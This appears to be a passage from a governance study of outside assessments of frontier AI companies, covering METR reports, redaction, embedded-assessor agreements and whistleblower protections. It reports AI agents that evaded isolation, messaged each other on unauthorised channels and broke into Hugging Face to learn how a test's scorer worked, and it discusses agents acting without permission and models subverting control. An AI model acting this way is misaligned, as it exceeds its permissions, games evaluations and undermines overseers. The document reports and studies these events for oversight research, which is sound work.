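In a progress report, METR (2025) described a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a single account of the industry. The first attempt was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought. They also provided private information about the model's abilities, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast their research was moving.

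METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the company approved which non-public facts METR could use, METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, but the companies' agreements with METR gave them no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier contracts, which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval.

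No company could block METR's conclusion or anything METR had learned from public sources, but each could remove any non-public fact about itself.

METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies could plausibly have started to operate without permission on a small scale, but could not have kept this up against a determined effort to stop them.

METR was unusually frank about what it had left out. It admitted that its dependence on good working relationships with companies had affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stood by its findings.

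Those choices are defensible in a report on the risk from the industry as a whole, but they remove much of the information needed to study governance. If one company required a senior manager's approval before staff could use a new model, while another let any team start immediately, that difference would be a finding about governance, but METR would have had a reason to leave it out.

METR also explicitly noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed several interesting details that did not meet this standard. A detail that matters little to an estimate of risk could be the main evidence in a study of who makes decisions.

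*Progress Report March* (2026), a shorter account METR wrote for its supporters, calls the exercise the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. It does not mention the effect of working relationships or that companies could leave the exercise in secret.

### Silent exit

Any company could withdraw from the pilot without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before asking for that approval, so a company could read METR's assessment of its weaknesses and then leave without outsiders ever learning that it had taken part.

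An invented example shows how this could distort the results. Suppose 80 companies join an assessment and 20 of them (25%) have a serious weakness. The assessors find every weakness and report accurately on every company that stays.

| Companies that withdraw | Companies that stay | Those with a serious weakness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| 10 of the 20 weak ones | 70 | 10 | 14% |
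| 16 of the 20 weak ones | 64 | 4 | 6% |
| Half of the weak ones and half of the others | 40 | 10 | 25% |

If half the weak companies leave and all the others stay, the share of weak companies in the published group falls from 25% to about 14%, though no company has become safer. The published group looks safer than the industry because weak companies were more likely to leave, even though the assessors made no mistakes and nobody lied to them. If weak and sound companies leave at the same rate, as in the last row, the share stays at 25%.

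The assessors could largely fix this by publishing the number of withdrawals. A reader who knew that ten of 80 companies had left could work out that the true share was between 12.5%, if none of the ten had a serious weakness, and 25%, if all of them did. Without that number, the reader has only the 14% figure and no reason to treat it as a range.

There are so few frontier companies that percentages mean little and a single exit can change the overall findings. If five companies join and the only weak one leaves, the report will accurately describe four sound companies. Publishing the number of exits would also protect privacy less in such a small group, because journalists would soon work out which company had left.

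The Frontier Risk Report lists the four companies that finished the assessment, but readers can't tell from the list whether any others started but did not finish. If those four were stronger than the rest of the industry, METR's warning would still hold, since even they were exposed to some risk, but the reassuring half of its conclusion would be less safe to apply to other companies.

A company can also benefit from the option to withdraw without using it. METR would have lost a large part of its evidence if any of the four companies had withdrawn, and each company presumably knew that when it asked for a redaction.

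METR had reason to offer silent exit, since the process had no established template and a company that feared publicity over withdrawing might have refused to begin. Refusals also distort the sample, but outsiders can see which companies are missing. The case for silent exit is weaker now that four companies have been through the process and know what to expect. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

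### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outside researchers in before its own investigation had finished. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR used about $400,000 in free API credits for the work.

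OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions before the work began. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a fair question, though the answer could shift some of the blame from the model to the test. METR found that the test probably had. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into by the intended route, and agents given an impossible task searched widely for ways to cheat.

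METR's assessment was limited to seven questions about the models and the test, and to an agreed period that began on 26 June. METR did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May. A governance researcher would want to know which staff knew about this in June and what they did, but the assessment did not cover those questions. METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, mainly to understand the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data.

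The Decoder reported that METR wanted outside investigators of such incidents to have broad access, including the ability to run the models and analyse their training data. METR could not run the main model involved in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it prevented METR from testing whether the model would do the same thing again.

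Under the agreement, METR could always describe the general scope and terms of the work, while OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. METR's private report had contained more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of those it had to leave out. METR said that, apart from the gaps it marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

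OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes. METR acknowledged worrying that a report on one incident might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next, and said this had influenced its decisions during drafting and redaction. Air accident investigators with legal powers have less reason to worry about this, because airlines can't refuse to be investigated.

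### More records than three people could read

OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have about nine seconds for each message or file, and no time left for the transcripts, most of which were extremely long.

The team therefore relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search the records and report on patterns. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data when making an early version of a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

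GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. METR found that the model often accepted the attacking agents' view of events uncritically, which may have made METR's account too charitable. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed.

METR argues that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, which seems right. But the number of agents that joined the attack is much easier to verify than what they were trying to do, so the counts are more trustworthy than the descriptions of motive. METR's team could only spot-check the AI's work, whereas in Saeri and colleagues' study of corporate documents, a person checked every final classification that a language model had made. Having another company's model repeat part of METR's analysis would have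 been a useful test, since it would be less likely to miss the same things.

METR was more successful at checking whether the data were complete. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first. The team then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which each was written. It concluded that the agents in its dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although small parts of many transcripts were missing.

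The commission that certified Facebook's data had no such check when half of the American users were missing from the data. The method takes little effort, and it works because two sets of records have to agree. It is limited because OpenAI supplied both sets, and because even if the team had traced all 100 messages, up to about 3% of the full collection could still plausibly have had no matching transcript.

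### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's third assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This matters for governance because a company whose models improve twice as fast has half as long to test safeguards before the next jump in ability. METR published the assessment on 5 November, a week after the work ended. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for just over 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

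In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's summary of what it saw. The material included test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used to train models, staff numbers, the amount of code that teams produced, and internal surveys. METR also saw forecasts for a future model and some of Anthropic's own analysis. Such forecasts could be very useful for studying governance because they can show what a company expected before it made a decision.

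METR conducted about 15 interviews with key staff on topics it had agreed with Anthropic in advance, which excluded particularly sensitive matters. Anthropic also withheld relevant information in a small number of cases. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR thought they knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably prevented misunderstandings, but METR was relying on Anthropic's employees to explain its data.

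METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
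|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

If the index had been rising by ten points a year, an estimate of 1.9 would mean that it rose by about 19 points in the latest year. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the scores, but not for uncertainty about how to analyse them. Other methods of analysis widen the range, and the lowest result is close to no acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for why the figure was lower when all developers' models were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

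Infobae reports that METR also warned that the index might exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. So the evidence that Anthropic sped up is fairly good, but the figure of two is much less certain.

Outsiders could not easily have reached this result from public models. Thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. An earlier Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the researchers' expectations biased the result.

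METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, not 80% of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, then on the simplest reading AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it called the 80% figure very uncertain.

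The staff polls gave a far more dramatic figure of about 12 times, but METR discounted them as very weak evidence. According to The Indian Express, that figure was roughly double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In interviews, which were more informative about how people worked, staff told METR that AI sped up research mostly by assisting them and seldom by doing whole projects alone.

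METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. An assessor who left after six days might have reported one of the earlier views as a finding.

### How redaction affects outside checking

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, METR wrote that, as a result, "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal."

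Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on grounds of safety as well as commercial secrecy. He wrote that if Anthropic revealed exactly what was driving the acceleration and other developers sped up too, the risks METR was worried about would get worse. He called the decision a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

He makes a strong case for withholding research methods, since a rival that learned where AI had sped up model training most would know where to invest. But it is hard to tell what else his argument would justify withholding. A competitor could learn something about how to go faster from almost any good evidence about why progress is fast, so the evidence most useful for checking METR's conclusion is also the easiest for Anthropic to justify removing.

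Redaction can mislead readers even when everyone acts honestly. Suppose an assessor has five measures of acceleration, which give 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.1, and settles on an estimate of 2. The company then removes the three that reveal most about its methods. Readers will suspect the assessor exaggerated if 1.2 and 1.6 remain, or was too cautious if 2.6 and 3.1 do. Readers can't correct for the missing measures, because the company chose them for their sensitivity and they may not be typical of the rest.

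Readers can't easily guess which way Anthropic's redactions bias the public evidence. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and signs of rapid progress could attract investors but also alarm regulators. Thezvi thinks METR was implying that the hidden evidence made a stronger case. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that members of METR's team also disagreed with one another. Outside statisticians could have helped most with those disagreements, but they can't examine them without the evidence.

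Better contracts could reduce the problem. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that separate terms for METR staff who now work inside Anthropic let METR publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Readers would then know which redactions METR thought unjustified. Anthropic could also agree to release the full report after a fixed delay, when much of it would be less useful to competitors.

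A second team could check the work sooner by signing the same confidentiality agreement, reading the 100 pages, and publishing whether it would have reached the same estimate. Daniel Krewski's team did something similar when it reanalysed the confidential health records behind the Six Cities study, though it could publish far more of its analysis. Academics who know how to combine conflicting measurements would be well suited to the task. Anthropic would have to share confidential information with a few more people, but would not have to publish any of it.

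## Agreements to place assessors inside AI companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Each of METR's earlier assessments had covered agreed questions over a set period. An assessor who stays longer and can look around might learn of a decision that nobody thought to list in a contract, such as the product team's choice to loosen the filter in the constructed case. By mid-November both companies had signed agreements, on very different terms.

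### The pledges and the White House Accord

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing assessors inside AI companies, and Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) uses the phrase "employee-like access" for what the company would provide. Altman used the same phrase when he promised evaluators access to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report.

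The phrase "employee-like access" is vague because employees of the same company see very different things. A risk analyst may read every test result but never see the board's papers. In the constructed case, an assessor with employee-like access would probably have seen the configuration log and the engineers' argument about the test, but perhaps not the committee's minutes. Anthropic has since specified that it gives assessors access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

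The White House Accord, which both companies signed on 29 September, seems to commit them to less. Anthropic describes its assessment clause as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Neither description mentions giving assessors the access an employee has or a right to publish. A company could satisfy either by paying a firm to test a filter and report privately to the board.

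OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. The blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, and fears the company is retreating from it.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and use of internal tools. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

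METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may then say what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

These terms suit the study of governance much better than those of any earlier METR assessment. "Safety practices" covers whether staff follow the company's rules, and an engineer could mention the loosened filter without asking a manager first. Under the exception for privileged material, though, the company might claim privilege over part of the release committee's minutes if a lawyer attends. METR's critical report of 5 November does not test the new terms, because it came from the separate 11-week assessment.

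METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News describes a system with three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission. Readers of an outside report on Anthropic will therefore need to know which terms the evaluator accepted. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face and others.

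Anthropic compares the top level with bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objects that the arrangement is far less independent. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners over a report it dislikes, whereas METR has access only while Anthropic's policy allows it.

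### OpenAI's four agreements

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September OpenAI named four areas for outside assessors to examine. One was the company's safety cases, where assessors were to ask whether the evidence supported a safety case and whether the team had followed its conditions. The second question is about governance practice. In the constructed example, if a safety case had required the filter to stay at its launch setting, an assessor who checked would find that the company had broken that condition.

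OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive or work against the people who control them. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the inner workings of models. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of their agreements in some detail.

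| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and would safeguards detect it? | How did the model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did existing tests miss? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Can analysis of a model's inner workings help to monitor and correct its training? |
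| Duration | Four months | None reported | Six weeks from early December | None reported |
| Material supplied | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, records of changes to training, flagged behaviour | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts, monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
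| Staff who may be interviewed | Researchers OpenAI has approved; others only after Apollo informs OpenAI | None reported | Researchers OpenAI has approved | None reported |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | A report under Transluce's editorial control, with no results on internal-only models | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |

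(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives rewards for successful actions.)

OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of how the company monitors its models, but have not yet settled its scope.

Under the Transluce agreement, the organization's staff will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's employees use, but they cannot tell the public what they find in it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, including those findings.

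Transluce can request more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. That list could be as useful to a student of governance as the findings about the models, because it will record OpenAI's decisions about its own oversight.

### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The agreement calls this confirmation an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to passages quoted by thezvi.

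Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the product team loosened the filter because a large customer had threatened to leave. If Apollo had access to the configuration log, it could look for the change there and publish the date and the new setting. The customer would probably not appear in the log, so Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the reason. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal but not the reason.

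A rule like this is sensible, since an employee may be mistaken, have heard the story secondhand or hold a grudge. A journalist can confirm one employee's account with another's, but it isn't clear that Apollo could count a second conversation as independent proof. In practice, Apollo may often have to seek confirmation from the company whose conduct is in question.

A request for attestation could also reveal who talked. OpenAI approves the researchers who may speak freely to Apollo, so it knows who they are. If it had approved eight and only two of them worked on the filter, a manager who saw a question about the filter could narrow the suspects to those two.

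The rule does little harm to research on models, because Apollo can rerun a test or count suspicious actions in a set of transcripts. It hinders research on governance much more, because that research depends more on what staff say.

### METR's proposal and its terms for companies

In October METR proposed a fuller programme for informing the public about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR wants to study three subjects at each developer:

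- **Alignment.** METR would analyse incidents inside the company, and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour.
- **Control.** It would ask whether AI agents working inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **Acceleration.** It would estimate how much AI is speeding up the growth of the company's capabilities.

OpenAI's agreement with METR covers part of this. The alignment assessment covers a single training run, which, according to a footnote to the announcement, is a narrower scope than METR's proposal for a broad survey. The planned monitoring assessment could cover some of the second subject. Neither assessment is about acceleration, which METR has so far studied in depth at Anthropic.

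METR also wanted different working conditions. A later Mother Jones article quotes METR's view that assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Under the November agreement, METR chooses its own priorities and experiments, but only within the selected run and the access OpenAI has agreed to.

METR's principle is that a company may redact non-public facts from METR's reports, but METR must be free to say that facts were redacted, as it was in its November review of Anthropic. Even this freedom is recent. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, it worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Apollo and Transluce obtained better terms from OpenAI five months later.

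A company that accepted METR's whole proposal would still disclose little about how it makes decisions, because the proposal's three subjects concern what AI systems do and how fast they improve. Incident records are the most likely exception, since a good record shows who noticed a problem, whom they told, and how long it took anyone to act.

### The dispute over OpenAI's pledge

Critics argue that these agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, had watched assessors negotiate for small improvements in access. In a statement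 quoted by thezvi, he recalled asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", because Altman had already made a public commitment. Tomek Korbak, another of the three, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

These former employees have a dispute with the company, so their view of its motives calls for some caution. Their account of the access is easier to trust because the published terms support it.

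Thezvi's other criticism matters more for the study of governance. He says that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is slightly too strong. Apollo will test, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' control, and the records of changes to training could show that OpenAI had done something it thought it had avoided. Transluce will see safety case documents. But nobody is assigned to check whether the right people saw the right evidence before a release, or whether a team kept to the conditions it had accepted. OpenAI had asked for the second check in its September document.

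The omission is odd because compliance is one of the easier things to assess. An assessor can find out whether a committee received a test result before or after it approved a launch without a mature science of alignment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature, and she is probably right about models. She argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests.

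OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

This reply is partly convincing. A company whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July has good reason to start with short projects, and both sides may learn from six weeks of work which terms cause trouble. Nathan Calvin, who criticised the METR agreement as extremely narrow, still thought the four projects were a reasonable first step. The lack of standards is a weaker defence. OpenAI had published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) in May, and Transluce will document its working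 conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Neither settles how to embed an assessor, but OpenAI could have copied the much broader terms that Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would be an early test of whether access deepens. It would include information on how safety test results inform decisions to release models, which is closer to governance than anything in the first phase. The two organisations have not finalised the details.

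### Money, selection and future access

Transluce, like METR, is taking no payment for its work, but both receive other things of value. METR uses its free access to companies' models for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs and providing devices and a workspace. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A nonprofit that uses a company's models for its daily work can avoid holding equity in the company more easily than it can avoid depending on it operationally.

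Goodfire's role is the least independent of the four. It will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and thezvi thinks this looks like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an organisation that helps correct a company's training is poorly placed to judge the result.

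Personal ties also matter in such a small field. Mother Jones notes that Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI last summer, is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board. Nothing suggests that this affected her work, and she has publicly called for companies to release far more evidence. But assessments should disclose such ties. OpenAI's protocols include provisions on disclosing conflicts and on cool-off periods, which usually limit how soon people can move between an assessor and the company it assessed.

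A company can influence an assessment without paying for it. OpenAI chose the four organisations and agreed a scope with each, and it must approve every member of Transluce's team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate grounds, but a company could use any of them to reject a persistent critic. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee has some power, since its chair, Zico Kolter, has said that it twice formally requested a delay to a model. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports this and also cites warning signs that OpenAI's nonprofit may not be supervising the company independently enough.

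Security gives companies a better reason for control. In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had acted outside the intended boundaries during tests by two outside partners. The partners' test setups were partly responsible. An assessor who works on company premises with company devices is less likely to cause such an accident or leak a model. That justifies background checks and a controlled workspace, but it doesn't explain why an assessor who has passed those checks should have to tell the company before having a serious conversation with one of its engineers.

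Even unrestricted access would be of limited use without enough people. Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. *The situation we are in*, by haggstrom, quotes a statement that describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the evaluations that companies and governments now ask of them. The shortage will probably get worse, because METR has agreed to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI at once. The shortage also makes companies' choice of assessor matter more, because few others could take over.

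Assessors also need the company's agreement for their next project. Transluce expects to publish its findings around the time that it and OpenAI settle the terms of the second assessment. A harsh report in January could make those talks harder, even if nobody at OpenAI threatens it. METR has admitted that good relations with companies affected its earlier work. A longer stay could increase the pressure, since people who share an office for months tend to become friends. Bank examiners also face that risk, but they don't need the bank's permission to return.

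### Could university researchers take part?

Anthropic and OpenAI have not named any university as a current or possible assessor. Academics could help with the staff shortage, and many have tenure, so their income depends less on a company's goodwill. The published terms would suit some academics much better than others.

Limits on publication would be hardest on doctoral students, who normally have to submit a thesis that others can read. A student in Transluce's position might spend most of six weeks on an internal-only model and be unable to publish any results. A professor with other projects could take that risk. Anthropic's middle level, which lets evaluators publish without the company's approval, is a more realistic basis for academic work than a contract that requires the company's consent for each paper.

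Confidentiality is a different problem. Under a rule like Apollo's, an academic who had promised her interviewees anonymity might have to ask their employer to confirm what one of them had told her. She could warn them of this, but then the most useful ones might say nothing. It would be better to negotiate a clause letting her publish claims that several employees had made separately, without the company's confirmation, as long as she gave the company a chance to respond. Public universities may also have to answer freedom-of-information requests, so the company would probably want her notes kept on its own devices. The contract would then have to prohibit its managers from reading them.

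Academics would find these timetables difficult but not impossible. Transluce announced its pilot less than three weeks before December, when the work was due to begin. An academic who first heard of such a project then would hardly have had time to get ethics approval and arrange cover for her teaching. Four months at a company, as in Apollo's agreement, would fit into a sabbatical if the company set the dates a year ahead. That much notice is practical for a study of governance, which changes slowly, but not for a study of a single training run.

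Conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of the best-qualified people. Many AI academics have received industry grants, and a strict rule against past funding would leave few candidates in some departments. Requiring assessors to disclose past grants and barring only those with current ones would be more workable. A cooling-off period would affect students more than professors, since so many new AI PhDs join companies, and a student who assessed OpenAI might have to give up the chance of a job there for a year or more.

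An academic could also join an evaluator's team for one part of a project. METR has criticised a company's staff survey in its reviews, and a survey researcher on secondment could design a better one without access to a model's weights. The evaluator would already have the contract and the secure workspace, but the researcher would have to accept the redaction terms the evaluator had agreed to, and the company could still refuse to approve her.

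Researchers can study the assessments without a company's approval. As each report comes out, they could record what the assessor asked to see, what the company refused to share, how long it took to respond, and whether the missing material affected the findings. They could then interview the assessors, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. Transluce has already promised to publish most of the information needed for the first record.

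## Evidence from employees, courts and regulators

Evidence about a company's governance sometimes reaches outsiders without any partnership. An employee copies a memo, a lawsuit forces the company to hand over emails, legislators call witnesses, or a law requires a report. In the constructed case, any of these could show that the product team loosened the filter. The company no longer decides alone what outsiders see, but the evidence is still selective, because an employee takes the documents that alarmed her and a lawyer requests those that might win the case.

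### Documents that employees take with them

Employees' disclosures have occasionally reached an academic directly. In 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of about 4,000 pages of internal documents that a paralegal had secretly copied while working on the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. The company sued the university to get the documents back and lost. In 1995 Glantz and his colleagues published their analysis in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

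Academics usually wait longer than regulators and journalists to see leaked documents. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, photographed thousands of pages of internal research and gave them in 2021 to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*. Most scholars could not search the papers until Harvard researchers opened an archive of them in 2023. Facebook complained that Haugen's selection was misleading. Any employee who leaks documents is open to that complaint, because employees take the documents that they can reach and that worry them. If an engineer in the constructed case leaked the memo arguing that the attack tasks were too easy, readers could establish that it was genuine but would not know whether the committee had answered it.

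Nothing comparable to either collection seems to exist for a frontier AI company. Researchers mostly have to rely on what former employees say, and contracts limit what those employees can disclose.

### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees choose between keeping their vested equity (shares they had already earned) and keeping the right to criticise the company. People who refused to sign away that right, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose millions of dollars, according to Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين*, which relays reports by Bloomberg and Vox. At least one former employee said that refusing had cost them equity worth several times their family's net worth.

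After Vox reported the terms, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. OpenAI promised to remove it from its exit papers and told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also released them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where those were mutual.

The worst problem such a contract creates for researchers is that they can't tell when it is influencing what people say. Vox reported that the agreement also barred people from acknowledging that it existed. An academic who interviewed former OpenAI staff in 2023 could therefore have heard mild answers and concluded that people had left on good terms. The 2024 change left ordinary confidentiality duties in place, so a former employee can now call a launch reckless but may still be barred from sharing the test results that would show whether she is right.

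California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gives more protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. This protection does not cover reports to academics, journalists or outside evaluators. The law also gives little help to an engineer who wants to describe a bad decision that threatened no catastrophe.

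### The dismissals of October 2026

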